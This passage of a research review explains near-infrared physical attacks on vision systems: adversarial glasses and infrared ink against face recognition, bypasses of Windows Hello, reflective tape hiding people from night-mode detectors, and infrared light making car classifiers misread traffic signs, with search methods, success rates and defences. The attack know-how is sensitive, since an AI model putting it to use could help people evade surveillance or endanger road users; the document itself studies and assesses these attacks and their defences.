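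Of the 18 pairs made for impersonation, 13 worked in at least nine photos out of ten and two never worked. Success depended mainly on the combination of wearer, victim and model, so the 180 photos are closer to 18 independent trials than to 180. The systems always named the most similar person in the gallery and could not answer "nobody". A login that requires a minimum similarity could reject an impersonator even if the victim was the closest match.

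One of the six models had gone through adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked images with correct labels to the training data. Here the added images showed faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles. The training hardly affected evasion, which still succeeded in 97% of photos, but the success rate for impersonation fell to 37%. One volunteer's impersonation succeeded in all ten photos, while the other two volunteers had one success between them.

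The glasses worked poorly against models that the researchers had not used in the optimisation. Between closely related models, evasion worked in 23 to 63% of photos and impersonation in 0 to 37%. When glasses made for these models were tested against a model with a different architecture, evasion worked in 0 to 13% and impersonation never worked. An attacker would therefore need the target model itself or a closely related one.

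### Patches that only the camera sees

In *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, Xie and colleagues (2025) replaced the glasses with transparent ink that absorbs near-infrared light. The skin should look bare to people, while the camera records dark patches on it. They also dropped the white-box assumption and used only the scores a model returns.

The ink can only darken the skin, so the attack depends on the shapes and positions of the patches. Xie and colleagues used several patches, each bounded by a closed curve. A centre point sets each patch's position, and a set of radii sets how far its edge extends in different directions. This takes far fewer numbers than specifying a pattern pixel by pixel, which makes a search without access to the model's internals feasible. The program keeps all patches off the eyes and mouth.

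The search method, differential evolution, maintains a population of candidate designs. In its standard form, it creates a new design by taking the difference between two candidates, scaling it and adding it to a third:

new design = A + F × (B − C)

A, B and C are lists of the numbers that describe three candidates, and F is a fixed scaling factor. The program mixes the result with an existing candidate, draws the patches on a stored face image and scores the image with the model. It keeps whichever of the two designs scores better for the attacker. The search takes large steps early on, when the candidates differ widely, and smaller steps as they become more alike.

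A patch drawn in a stored image may not match ink on skin, because the skin's brightness depends on how much of the LEDs' light reaches that part of the face and returns to the camera. The same ink can therefore look different on the forehead and on the side of the nose. Xie and colleagues modeled how skin reflects near-infrared light and used the model to bring the simulated pixel values closer to the recorded ones. Without this correction, the search might produce a design that relies on a contrast the ink can't create.

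In digital tests, evasion succeeded in 79% of cases on average. The paper's overall figure of 65.45% combines evasion and impersonation, so impersonation succeeded in roughly 52% of cases if both goals count equally. In the physical test, the average success rate across models was 82.46%, compared with 64.18% for the earlier method.

The figure for the physical test comes from a single 35-second video of about 350 frames. The wearer's head turns during the video, so the frames show the face from more than one angle, but they are not separate trials. Xie and colleagues do not state how many people took part. They tested the ink only at 850 nanometres, and a camera with LEDs at another wavelength might record paler patches.

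Some of the effect comes from having dark patches on the face. Ink in random places, without the optimisation, still had a success rate of 45.84%. Consistent with this, Microsoft's *Why didn't Windows Hello facial recognition recognize me?* lists unusual make-up that is visible in infrared among the possible causes of a failed login.

Impersonation with real ink remains unproven. For the physical test, Xie and colleagues report the score for the wearer's true identity but not how often the model misidentified the wearer as the intended victim. A lower score for the true identity is evidence only of evasion.

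### Eight thousand queries and an unseen patch

The search scores 40 candidates per round for up to 200 rounds, so one design can take as many as 8,000 queries. Wang and colleagues include query count among the standard measures of a black-box attack because an attack with fewer queries is more efficient and harder to notice.

The search needs a score from every query, as does the black-box attack proposed for the LED cap, and a login that only accepts or refuses a face does not provide one. The search also submits edited images, but a camera at a door captures only what is in front of it, so testing thousands of candidates would mean washing off the ink and repainting it each time.

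The attack is more realistic if the attacker has a copy of the recognition software or can upload pictures to a service that returns similarity scores. Anyone else would have to run the search on a substitute model and rely on the result transferring to the real system, and transfer was weak for the printed glasses.

The claim that the ink is invisible also needs qualification, because Xie and colleagues did not ask observers whether they could spot it. Transparent ink may still leave a shine or a visible edge on skin, which a border officer could notice when looking at a traveller's face from about a metre away under good light. Anyone watching the infrared picture would see the patches as dark blotches on the face. The ink is best suited to an unattended camera with other people nearby, who might notice strange glasses but would see nothing odd about bare skin.

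### How attackers have bypassed infrared face login

The known infrared attacks on Windows Hello copied the victim's infrared appearance instead of altering the attacker's own. In 2017, researchers fooled older versions with a laser-printed near-infrared photo of the owner, as Digital Trends reported. George and Marcel measured the same weakness in other systems eight years later.

In 2021 the security company CyberArk got past the Windows Hello face login without presenting a face to the camera. *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2023) describes how the researchers connected a device that imitated a camera and supplied a stored infrared image of the user. Windows checked only the infrared image, so the login succeeded even though the accompanying colour pictures showed the cartoon character SpongeBob.

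The attacker needed the victim's computer and an infrared image of the victim, according to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021). CyberArk had no evidence that anyone had used the method outside its tests. Microsoft's update addressed the false camera by restricting face login to trusted cameras, but face login still relied on infrared alone.

In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) modified a screen to show near-infrared video, which designers of face logins had assumed no available display could do. They played recorded infrared videos of 22 volunteers to Windows Hello cameras from Dell, HP and Lenovo and unlocked the login for every volunteer.

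Infrared footage of a victim is harder to obtain than ordinary video, and Tsarfati had thought that converting a colour picture to infrared could be extremely difficult. Hu and colleagues trained a generative model to do it. The converted videos unlocked an HP camera in 97.73% of attempts when the training data included nine matched pairs of colour and infrared photos of the victim, and in 61.25% when it included one pair. The attacker therefore still needs at least one infrared picture of the victim, but not an infrared video.

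Hu and colleagues informed Microsoft in September 2024, and Microsoft released a fix in April 2025. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-26644* (2025), classes the flaw as a failure to handle "adversarial input perturbations", which fits ink on a face better than a replayed video. Since the update, a face must also be visible to the colour camera, according to Microsoft's release notes (2025). The replay attack fails this check because the modified screen does not show a usable colour image.

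After the update, face login could fail in low light or with the colour camera covered, which Microsoft described as a deliberate change for security. This removed part of the reason for using near-infrared. According to Microsoft's *Low light sign-in for Windows Hello facial recognition*, Windows now brightens the screen when the infrared camera detects a face but the colour camera doesn't. This lets login work in a dark room again, but it relies on visible light from the screen.

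Requiring a visible face would do little against ink if the colour camera only checks that a face is present, because the wearer has a real one. Depth sensors, which Hu and colleagues recommend as a defence against replayed videos, would also do little. They can distinguish a flat screen from a head, but a thin layer of ink doesn't change the head's shape.

Comparing the infrared and colour images could work better, since dark patches that appear only in the infrared image would be suspicious. But many systems that match infrared faces to colour photos capture no colour image at login. George and Marcel therefore call for detectors that can spot fakes from near-infrared images alone. They expect evasion with absorbing inks to be easier than the impersonation they tested. The commercial detector in their study already rejected 30% of genuine near-infrared faces and missed nearly all the laser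 prints.

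## Reflective and dark tape against night-mode security cameras

A security camera in night mode also lights the scene with its own near-infrared LEDs, but its software usually detects whole people rather than recognising faces. Niu and colleagues hid people from such software by putting two kinds of tape on their clothes. Retroreflective tape, which sends light back towards its source, appears white in the camera's image, and insulating tape appears black. They used a computer to choose which parts of the body to make white and which black. In photographs taken from three to five metres away, the pattern reduced detections by 88%.

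### Why night images are easy to manipulate

In night mode, clothes lose much of their texture as well as their colour. Niu and colleagues photographed the same clothes with one camera through different filters. Patterns that were clear in visible light faded when the filter passed only wavelengths above 700 nanometres, and faded further when it passed only a narrow band around 850 nanometres.

Dyed fabrics reflect infrared light to a similar degree, so a black jacket and a white shirt can look much the same at night. The researchers measured reflectance at 50 points in a scene and found that it varied widely in visible light but was almost the same around 850 nanometres. The camera maker Axis warns in *IR in surveillance* (2026) that a dark jacket may appear much lighter in night mode. Niu and colleagues argue that because such images show mostly plain, pale clothes, a detector trained on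 them can easily fail when clothing has strong contrasts.

The position of the LEDs lets an attacker create those contrasts. Ordinary cloth scatters light in all directions, so only a small part of it reaches the lens. Retroreflective material contains tiny glass beads or prisms that send light back towards its source, even if the surface is tilted. *Performance of retroreflective road equipment* (2012) explains that the light returns in a narrow beam. The LEDs surround the lens, so the lens is inside that beam. The effect is strong on number plates, which, according to Axis, reflect much more infrared than anything else in the image and so are easier for software to find.

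The light reflected by the tape can exceed the brightest value the sensor can record. A camera with automatic exposure then darkens the whole image, including the wearer's face and hands. Black retroreflective tape looked as bright to the camera as other colours did, so an attacker can match the tape to the clothes.

### Searching 67 million patterns

To design the pattern, Niu and colleagues divided the surface of a standard 3D human body model into 31 parts. They kept five parts black (the head, hands and feet) because tape is hard to attach there and they had no data on how these parts look in near-infrared. Each of the other 26 parts could be black or white, which gives 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible patterns.

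The researchers posed 428 model bodies using recordings of human movement, rendered each from 25 camera positions, and placed the figures on real near-infrared backgrounds photographed at night. They used 80% of the 10,700 views for the search and kept the rest for testing. Averaging over these views served the same purpose as expectation over transformation.

A genetic search then improved a population of 1,000 patterns. In each round, the computer measured the detector's average confidence c for each pattern and converted it into a score:

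f = (c_max − c) / (c_max − c_min)

Here c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest averages in the population. If they are 0.8 and 0.3, a pattern with an average of 0.4 scores 0.8. The worst pattern scores 0 and the best scores 1. The computer picked patterns for the next round with probabilities proportional to these scores. It then took some pairs of patterns and swapped everything after a randomly chosen part, and occasionally changed a single part from black to white or from white to black.

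The search never used the detector's internals, but it needed many queries. Testing 1,000 patterns on 300 images each takes 300,000 queries per round, and testing all 67 million patterns would take about 67,000 times as many. The search is practical only for an attacker with a copy of the detector. Niu and colleagues attacked YOLOv5s, which anyone can download, and did not test whether the attack transfers to other detectors.

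### Results on computer-generated figures

The researchers attacked two versions of YOLOv5s. One was the official version, trained on ordinary photos. They trained the other further on 13,000 near-infrared video frames of 13 people. The success rate is the percentage by which the pattern reduced the number of detections:

| Pattern on the figure | Official version | Version trained on near-infrared |
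|---|---|---|
| All black | 0.7% | 75.9% |
| All white except the head | 23.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 12.9% | 79.8% |
| Searched, with head, hands and feet black | 46.6% | 93.4% |
| Searched, with only the head black | 56.2% | 94.1% |

The detector retrained on near-infrared images may have failed to recognise flat, computer-drawn figures as people at all. It had learned from real footage of only 13 people, and in the control tests it missed three quarters of the plain black figures, which the official version almost always found. Most of its 93% failure rate therefore has little to do with the search for an effective pattern, although the searched pattern did hide about two thirds of the figures that a random pattern left visible. Niu and colleagues conclude instead that this retraining made the detector less robust.

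The effect of the search is clearer with the official version, which found nearly all the black figures. The searched pattern hid twice as many figures from it as the all-white pattern did, but the official version still found more than half of the figures with the searched pattern.

### Results with real tape

For the physical test, the researchers put tape on clothes and photographed the wearer from all sides and in different poses. They tested only the official version of the detector.

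| Distance | Detection rate without tape | Success rate, all white | Success rate, searched pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 100% | 32.6% | 76.2% |
| 4 m | 98.8% | 33.7% | 91.2% |
| 5 m | 96.3% | 28.3% | 96.4% |
| Average | 98.4% | 31.5% | 87.9% |

The comparison with all-white clothing is good evidence that the arrangement of the tape matters, because the pattern found by search eliminated about four fifths of the detections that remained with white tape alone. Niu and colleagues did not photograph anyone in a random or all-black pattern, but both had worked less well than all white against this detector in the digital test.

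They also give no confidence threshold, which would normally make the success rate hard to interpret, but the detector's average confidence fell from 0.81 without tape to 0.09 with the searched pattern. If that average includes every photograph, at most about 35% of them can have scored 0.25 or higher, so the attack did not depend on an unusually high threshold.

Attacks usually work less well in physical tests than in digital ones, but this one's success rate rose from 47% or 56% in digital tests to 88% in the physical test. Niu and colleagues do not explain the increase. One possible reason is that real tape can make the camera darken the rest of the image, an effect that the flat black and white figures imitated only roughly. The photographs also covered a narrow range of distances, and the computer-generated views may have included harder ones. All-white clothing did better in the physical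 test too, so the pattern cannot account for the whole increase.

The attack worked better at five metres than at three. At close range the insulating tape no longer looked fully black, and the head, hands and feet became more visible. The all-white clothing did not work better at the longer distance, which suggests that the improvement came from the pattern and not just from the person appearing smaller. Niu and colleagues expect the attack to suit real security cameras, which are usually some distance from the people they film, but they did not test it beyond five metres.

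They report no separate results for front, side and back views. Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) found in *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* that angle can matter a great deal even without tape. They filmed a person standing still at night, five metres from a camera mounted at 1.8 metres. The Faster R-CNN detector's average confidence was 1.0 from straight ahead but 0.55 from one side. Poor side views cannot explain the tape's success, because YOLOv5s detected the person without tape in at least 96% of cases, but they could still make the tape more effective from some directions than from others.

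### How reliable night detection is without an attack

Newer detectors also find people less reliably in near-infrared images than in colour or thermal ones. Bie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Pedestrian Detection with Uncertain Modality*, collected 8,281 sets of matching colour, near-infrared and thermal images of pedestrians and trained detectors on each kind separately. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, average precision was 69 to 73% for near-infrared, 74 to 78% for colour and 91 to 93% for thermal images, depending on the network. Their own detector reached about 97% using all three kinds together.

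The images were taken between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., so these figures cover daytime as well as night mode. Daylight probably helped the colour detectors. The images also include heavily obscured people and views from a drone at least 50 metres up, which may be why the scores are so much lower than the 98% detection rate in the tape experiment, where one person was close to the camera.

Bie and colleagues describe near-infrared images as rich in texture compared with thermal images, which show little more than a silhouette, and with colour images taken in the dark. This seems to contradict the explanation for the tape attack, but Niu and colleagues are comparing near-infrared with colour images taken in good light. A near-infrared image can show folds, faces and outlines even if the print on a shirt has disappeared.

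### Reflective strips in front of cars

Retroreflective clothing can also disrupt commercial systems unintentionally. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025), Kidd and Spivey of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three 2023 cars towards a dummy crossing a dark road. The headlights supplied visible light, not infrared, but retroreflective material works the same way for both.

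*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) describes tests of a Mazda CX-5 and a Honda CR-V with a dummy. When the dummy wore plain black and the cars used low beams, the CX-5 slowed by 30 to 84% and the CR-V by 0 to 39%, depending on the street lighting. Neither car slowed in any trial when the dummy had retroreflective strips on its limbs and joints, a layout that helps human drivers recognise a moving person.

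Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have interpreted the strips as separate segments instead of a complete body, though they say the cause is unclear. The Mazda slowed by 53 to 62% for a fully reflective jacket, which fits this idea. The Honda did not slow for the jacket either, so brightness alone may have been enough to disrupt its detection. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every trial but one, when it slowed by 82%, so pedestrian detection can work despite reflective strips.

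Few other studies have examined reflective attacks against person detectors. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025) mentions one from 2024, which treated reflective material as plain white patches and tested it only in simulation.

### What would weaken the attack

Moving the LEDs away from the lens would remove the white half of the pattern, because the reflected beam would return to the LEDs and miss the camera. From five metres away, an LED three centimetres from the lens is about a third of a degree off the camera's line of sight, while a separate lamp one metre to the side is about 11 degrees off. Without the glare, the wearer might look much like the plain black figure, which the official version of YOLOv5s almost always detected.

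Separate infrared lamps are already on the market, and Axis says they generally reach further than built-in LEDs. Niu and colleagues object that a separate lamp takes up space and that something may block its light. The protection also shrinks with distance, since a person 50 metres away sees a lamp one metre from the camera at an angle of only about one degree from it. Some installations use both kinds of lamp, and their built-in LEDs would still produce the glare.

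Polarising filters might reduce the glare without moving the LEDs. Tsuruoka and colleagues tested them against retroreflective patches on traffic signs lit by headlights, with one filter on the light source and another on the camera. The filters defeated the attack in at least 75% of cases for stop signs and speed limit signs when the patches used tiny prisms. Nobody has reported the same test on a night-mode camera, where losing light would be a serious drawback. Each filter blocks about half of unpolarised light, so the camera would receive at most about a quarter of the light it now gets from ordinary clothing.

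Niu and colleagues also propose training detectors on images of people wearing the adversarial patterns, but they did not try it. A detector that had learned one pattern might still miss another, and an attacker with a copy of the new detector could repeat the search. Training on many different arrangements, including ordinary safety clothing, would leave the attacker fewer useful patterns to find. The researchers' own near-infrared training set had only 13 people, too few to show what a well-trained night detector could do.

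A guard watching the screen would still see the wearer, and the pattern's glaring white patches would make the wearer more conspicuous than a person in ordinary clothes. The attack is useful mainly where software decides which footage a guard looks at, or where nobody is watching.

Niu and colleagues say the tape blends in with the clothes, based on photographs taken in normal and low light. They did not ask observers or test the tape with a torch. Retroreflective tape of any colour can shine in a torch beam or a car's headlights for the same reason it shines for the camera, so a guard on patrol might notice the wearer before the software does.

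## Infrared light cast on traffic signs

Many car cameras have no IR-cut filter, so infrared light can change the images a car's software uses to recognize traffic signs. Researchers have tried four light sources since 2021: LEDs aimed at the camera, a laser spot on the sign, a flashlight that projects a pattern onto the sign, and a spinning display in front of the sign. Only the flashlight reliably made a classifier report the wrong sign that the researchers had chosen.

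### From the camera to the sign

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *I Can See the Light*, pointed infrared LEDs directly at car cameras, a method they call the ICSL attack. They used it to make nonexistent traffic lights and objects appear, and to disrupt the software that maps the surroundings and works out the car's position. That software tracks distinctive points from image to image, and it can select the infrared spots as some of those points.

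The ICSL tests included a Tesla Model 3. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) write in *WIP*, an early report on a rival method, that the LEDs fooled the car's recognition of traffic lights and of vehicles ahead. They point out that the tests did not cover traffic signs or moving cars. A moving car is harder to attack because the attacker has to keep the light on the camera. LED light also spreads out quickly, so the attack needed 30 watts at 12 metres.

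Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, avoided both difficulties by shining an infrared laser at the sign instead. The beam stays narrow, and because the sign doesn't move, the attacker can aim once and every passing camera without an infrared filter records the spot. The attack worked with the laser 25 metres from the sign at 26 milliwatts, about a thousandth of the LEDs' power, but failed completely at greater distances.

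The researchers searched for the most effective laser spot by adjusting its horizontal and vertical position, its diameter and the laser's power. They photographed real spots of various sizes and strengths, pasted them into stored images and kept the combination of settings that most lowered the model's score for the correct label. They used the model's scores but not its internal workings.

In indoor tests with the researchers' main camera, the chosen spots misled every tested model every time. Depending on the model, randomly placed spots worked in 0 to 20% of cases on a stop sign and 10 to 100% on a speed limit sign, perhaps because the purplish spot stands out more on white than on red. A spot designed for a stop sign at 100 lux, the brightness of a dim room, lost much of its effect above 230 lux, while the attack on the speed limit sign still worked at 300 lux.

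The team then drove a camera towards the signs from 12 metres away at 5 to 13 km/h. The classifiers were wrong in 80 to 100% of frames, both at night and in daylight of about 980 lux. The daytime attack needed up to 226 milliwatts, with the laser only 1.5 metres from the sign. Sato and colleagues expect that an attack in strong sunshine would need a laser of more than 500 milliwatts, which is in the most hazardous class, and they did not test it for safety reasons.

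The laser attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. In the early tests, the wrong labels included "bicycle crossing" and "yield". The attacker cannot rely on getting a particular label, because the real laser spot often produced a different error from the simulated one. In the night drives past the speed limit sign, the classifiers were wrong in at least 99% of frames, but the real and simulated results matched in at most 31%.

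### A flashlight that projects a pattern

Zimmer and colleagues placed a transparent film printed with squares in front of an infrared flashlight. The squares cast shadows on the sign, and the flashlight illuminates the rest. In the camera's image, the lit areas take on an infrared tint, while the shaded squares keep their normal colours.

The pattern is a 16 by 16 grid of squares, which gives the attacker far more freedom than a single spot. Even if only 200 of the 256 squares fall on the sign, there are about 10⁶⁰ ways to shade them. A single spot can obscure part of a sign, but the classifier's output then depends on what is still visible. Many small squares can also create shapes and edges that the classifier associates with a specific different sign, even if a person would see only a jumble of blocks.

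To test patterns on stored photos, Zimmer and colleagues needed to predict how the lamp would change each colour. They used this formula:

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c × VIS_r

Here c stands for red, green or blue. Without the lamp, the pixel's value in that channel is VIS_c and its red value is VIS_r. The factor ρ_c (rho) describes how strongly the lamp affects the channel. Suppose a pixel on a stop sign has red, green and blue values of 120, 40 and 40, and the three factors are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. The lamp then changes the values to 180, 64 and 64.

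The formula uses the red value for all three channels. Red and white areas have high red values, so the lamp changes them a lot, while black numerals barely change. The factors shrink as the surroundings get brighter.

The researchers checked the formula against photos of signs under a real infrared lamp. All patterns designed on these photos caused some error, compared with 88 to 94% of those designed on simulated photos. The simulation therefore seems to slightly understate the effect of real light.

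### Choosing the wrong answer

The search for a targeted pattern tries to reduce a single number:

loss = highest score of any other label − score of the wanted label

If a stop sign scores 0.60 as "stop" and 0.25 as "speed limit 50", the loss is 0.35. Once the loss falls below zero, "speed limit 50" has the highest score and the attack has succeeded. For an untargeted attack, the computer instead subtracts the highest wrong score from the correct label's score, so the attack can use whichever wrong label is easiest to reach.

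The search starts with a random set of squares, for example 192 of the 256. The computer replaces half of them with new random squares, queries the classifier and keeps the change only if the loss falls. It replaces fewer squares as the search goes on, eventually one at a time, to refine the promising arrangement found in the early rounds.

This simple method did better than three more elaborate ones, including a genetic search like the one used for the reflective tape. It succeeded in 91% of untargeted attacks on average, about twice the rate for randomly placed squares. In near darkness, an untargeted attack on a German sign took 68 queries on average. Getting a German stop sign classified as a chosen speed limit took 376.

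### Why daylight weakens the attack

The digital tests used two standard collections of sign photos, one German and one American, with a separate classifier for each. The success rates depended on the intended error and on the ambient light:

| Intended error | 10 lux | 1,000 lux | 2,000 lux | 3,000 lux | 4,000 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German speed limit read as the lowest limit | 96.1% | 95.6% | 92.5% | 81.4% | 41.1% |
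| German stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | 76.4% | 73.4% | 69.2% | 57.2% | 15.1% |
| American stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | 98.5% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 59.3% |
| German sign read as any other sign | 95.1% | 94.9% | 93.6% | 89.0% | 67.9% |

The German stop sign was the hardest sign to attack at every light level, probably because it looks so different from a speed limit sign. At 4,000 lux, the targeted attack on it worked in only about one case in seven, while two thirds of untargeted attacks succeeded. The faint tint that remains at that brightness can be enough to make a classifier misread the sign, but not to imitate a particular sign. The American classifier was easier to mislead, which Zimmer and colleagues attribute partly to its having fewer possible labels.

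The simulations went up to 5,000 lux, which Zimmer and colleagues describe as a brightly lit outdoor environment. Full daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux even out of direct sun, and direct sunlight can reach several times that. A stronger lamp would extend the range. The first lamp, at 5 watts, worked up to 300 lux, and its 12-watt replacement produced clear patterns up to 1,100 lux, though both limits are closer to the light on a gloomy day than on a sunny one.

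### The flashlight in front of a real sign

For the physical tests, the researchers made ten patterns for each type of error and set the lamp two metres from the sign, in about 1,000 lux. They used expectation over transformation to make the patterns work despite changes in perspective, distance, brightness and alignment. With the camera four metres in front of the sign and two metres to the side, all the patterns worked indoors. Outdoors, nine of the ten patterns designed to make the classifier report a lower speed limit worked, as did eight of the ten for a higher limit and all ten for misreading a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

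The result for stop signs was perfect in the physical test but 73% in the digital test at the same brightness. This may be because the physical test covered only one pair of labels for each type of error, whereas the digital test paired the stop sign with eight speed limits. The physical test also allowed 2,500 queries for each pattern. The choice of signs still matters, since only seven of ten patterns in a separate outdoor test caused a yield sign to be misclassified as a priority road sign.

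Average success stayed above 90% at almost every camera position tested. The researchers varied the camera's distance from four to nine metres and shifted it half a metre to either side, which changed the viewing angle from about 27 to 10 degrees. Success fell at one steep angle, where the camera received less of the reflected light, and when the camera was far back and close to the sign's side of the road, where the lamp's own reflection became more prominent. Car headlights made no significant difference. A second camera, of a type used in autonomous driving, misread nine of ten patterns for a lower speed limit.

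The team also drove towards the signs from 30 metres away and counted the share of frames in which the attack worked:

| Intended error | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Sign read as any other sign | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 79.8% | 85.7% |

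Hiding the sign worked better at 30 km/h than at 10 km/h, so speed alone does not explain the differences. Zimmer and colleagues suspect that small changes in the car's path and in conditions over several hours of testing contributed. At 30 km/h the whole approach takes only 3.6 seconds. For safety reasons, they did not test higher speeds.

### A spinning display

The flashlight's pattern stays the same until someone changes the film. Kühr and colleagues wanted a source that an attacker could switch on for one car and off for the next, so they built a display from a row of infrared LEDs on rotating blades, like the spinning "hologram" fans used in advertising. As the blades turn, a camera records the moving lights as a bright disc or as separate sectors. When the LEDs are off, the fast-moving blades look almost transparent, so people and cameras can still see the sign behind them.

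The camera captures the complete pattern only if its exposure lasts for at least one rotation:

exposure time ≥ 1 / rotations per second

A display that turns 30 times a second appears complete in an image only if the exposure lasts at least 1/30 of a second, or about 33 milliseconds. A camera recording 30 frames a second cannot expose for longer than that, so a slower display would never appear complete. In daylight, a camera might expose for only one millisecond, so the blades would have to turn 1,000 times a second. The researchers therefore limit the attack to dusk, night and similarly dim conditions.

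To choose the display's position, a computer pasted photos of it at many points on a picture of the sign, varied the brightness, size and perspective, and counted the classifier's mistakes. Kühr and colleagues then mounted a display 30 centimetres across in front of a real stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign. The bright disc misled two common image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small, in these shares of video frames:

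| Sign and classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, ConvNeXt small | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h sign, ResNet-50 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 56.0% |
| 30 km/h sign, ConvNeXt small | 4.1% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |

With the LEDs off and the blades still turning, both classifiers identified every image correctly, so the light caused the errors. The light's position mattered most at close range. When the researchers moved the disc over the letter "S" of the stop sign, ResNet-50 misclassified only 1 to 5% of frames at 5 and 10 metres, but 86 to 100% at 15 and 20 metres. At the longer distances, glare alone seems to spoil enough of the sign to cause errors.

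The most common wrong label was "no vehicles". In Germany this sign is a white disc with a red rim, and a speed limit sign or stop sign looks roughly like that when a bright disc covers its number or middle. The attacker can choose the shape and position of the light but has little control over its colour in the image, so the display can imitate a particular sign in fewer ways than the flashlight can.

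Under headlights at night, the disc attack on the speed limit sign succeeded in 88 to 100% of frames at five metres, up from 3 to 4% in the earlier tests, because the camera adjusted to the dark and recorded stronger glare. A pattern of two sectors was less reliable. When it was used on the stop sign at 15 and 20 metres, ConvNeXt small misclassified the sign in less than 8% of frames because the exposure was too short to capture the pattern's shape accurately.

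The researchers ran the same daytime images through ten more models, including two object detectors. The disc in front of the stop sign misled ten of the twelve models in every frame at 20 metres, although one of those ten also made mistakes with the LEDs off. At five metres, eight of the twelve recognised the stop sign in every frame. A car might therefore identify the sign only at the last moment. At 30 km/h, it needs about five metres to stop even if it brakes hard immediately.

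Kühr and colleagues also attached a smaller display to the speed limit sign in an indoor car park and drove towards it five times from 30 metres away at up to 10 km/h. Five of the seven models tested were wrong in 58 to 98% of frames, and the other two in 23 to 64%.

### From research classifiers to production cars

The only production car tested in these four studies was the Tesla in the ICSL experiments, where the LEDs shone at its camera rather than at a sign. That test showed infrared light can disturb a commercial system. The sign attacks used separate cameras and research models, and the classifiers often received images already cropped to the sign. A production car has to find the sign first, track it over many frames and decide whether to act on it.

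Results from visible attacks suggest that an attack can lose much of its effect in a real car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that earlier physical attacks succeeded much less often against commercial systems than expected. Infrared attacks might do better or worse, since infrared light changes the image differently from a sticker or a printed pattern.

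An attack that hides a stop sign in 80% of frames may still fail if a commercial system remembers signs it has detected, because the remaining 20% give the car many chances to detect the sign. In one of their videos, Zimmer and colleagues report the intended wrong label in all but one of 163 frames. A system that stored the first correct reading would still recover, but one that waited for several matching readings could ignore that single frame. Remembering signs could also help the attacker if the car stored a false speed limit before it read the real one.

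The distance at which a car first reads the sign therefore matters. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 30 metres to stop comfortably, so it has to recognise a stop sign from further away than that. Zimmer's and Kühr's drives began 30 metres from the sign, and Sato's began 12 metres away. None of these drives shows whether the light would mislead a system that had already read the sign from 50 or 60 metres.

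An attacker also needs a pattern that works on the car's own model. Zimmer and colleagues argue that the attacker does not need direct access to that model because their patterns transfer between classifiers. In digital tests at 10 lux, patterns made for one type of network misled another in 56 to 77% of cases. Those tests counted any wrong label as a success, so they do not show that a chosen error, such as "stop" read as "speed limit 50", would transfer. Sato's laser spots transferred perfectly for speed limit signs, but for stop signs they failed in five of six combinations of training data and new model.

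A car could use map data to catch some misread signs. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can slow down even if its camera detects a speed limit sign instead. But Zimmer and colleagues argue that map data is often missing or outdated on new roads and at construction sites. They also expect a car to brake if it reads a limit of 20 km/h where the map lists 80, which would be dangerous in fast traffic. This second argument is weaker for a missed stop sign, because following the map would be the cautious choice.

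Radar and lidar, which measure distances with radio waves and laser light, normally cannot read the text on a sign. If the car missed a stop sign, they could still detect a vehicle crossing the junction and prevent a collision. A human driver can read the sign correctly, but has no visible clue that the software is about to misread it.

Zimmer and colleagues reported their attack and a method for detecting it to Mercedes, Tesla, the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye and the sensor makers Sony and OnSemi. They do not mention any replies. A researcher at Toyota's own laboratory helped develop the laser attack. According to Toyota's *ITL researcher received the Best Paper and Best Demo Awards*, the company studies such attacks to prepare better defences. Sato and colleagues recommend that car makers use infrared filters or other adequate protection. Kühr and colleagues found that such a filter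 made their display disappear from the image, but adding one to cars already on the road may be impractical.

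## Infrared filters and other defences for ordinary cameras

An IR-cut filter stops attacks that add near-infrared light to a scene, but only while it is in front of the sensor. It does not protect against infrared-absorbing ink on a face or reflective tape on clothes, because those attacks target cameras that need near-infrared light to work in the dark. Many other cameras lack the filter too, so researchers have also tried to detect infrared attacks with software.

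### One sensor with and without a filter

Kühr and colleagues filmed their spinning infrared display with two versions of the Sony IMX708 sensor that differed only in whether they had an IR-cut filter. The classifiers ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small misread the sign in every image taken without the filter, but correctly classified every image taken with it, at an average confidence of about 93%. The outcome was the same whether the display showed a full disc or two sectors.

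The filter does not seem to have made the sign harder to read. In earlier stop sign tests by Kühr and colleagues, with no filter on the sensor and the display's LEDs off, ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 98% and ConvNeXt small 71%. The filtered images looked darker, but the team attributes this to the missing infrared reflections rather than to the filter itself.

A filter works with any model because it blocks infrared before it reaches the camera's sensor. It should also stop the LED cap, the laser spot and the flashlight pattern, although this test covered only the display's small LEDs. No filter blocks infrared completely. If one let through 1%, an attacker would need 100 times as much power for the same effect. The laser that worked at 26 milliwatts would need 2.6 watts, far into the most hazardous laser class, and LEDs that strong on a cap would burn the wearer's skin.

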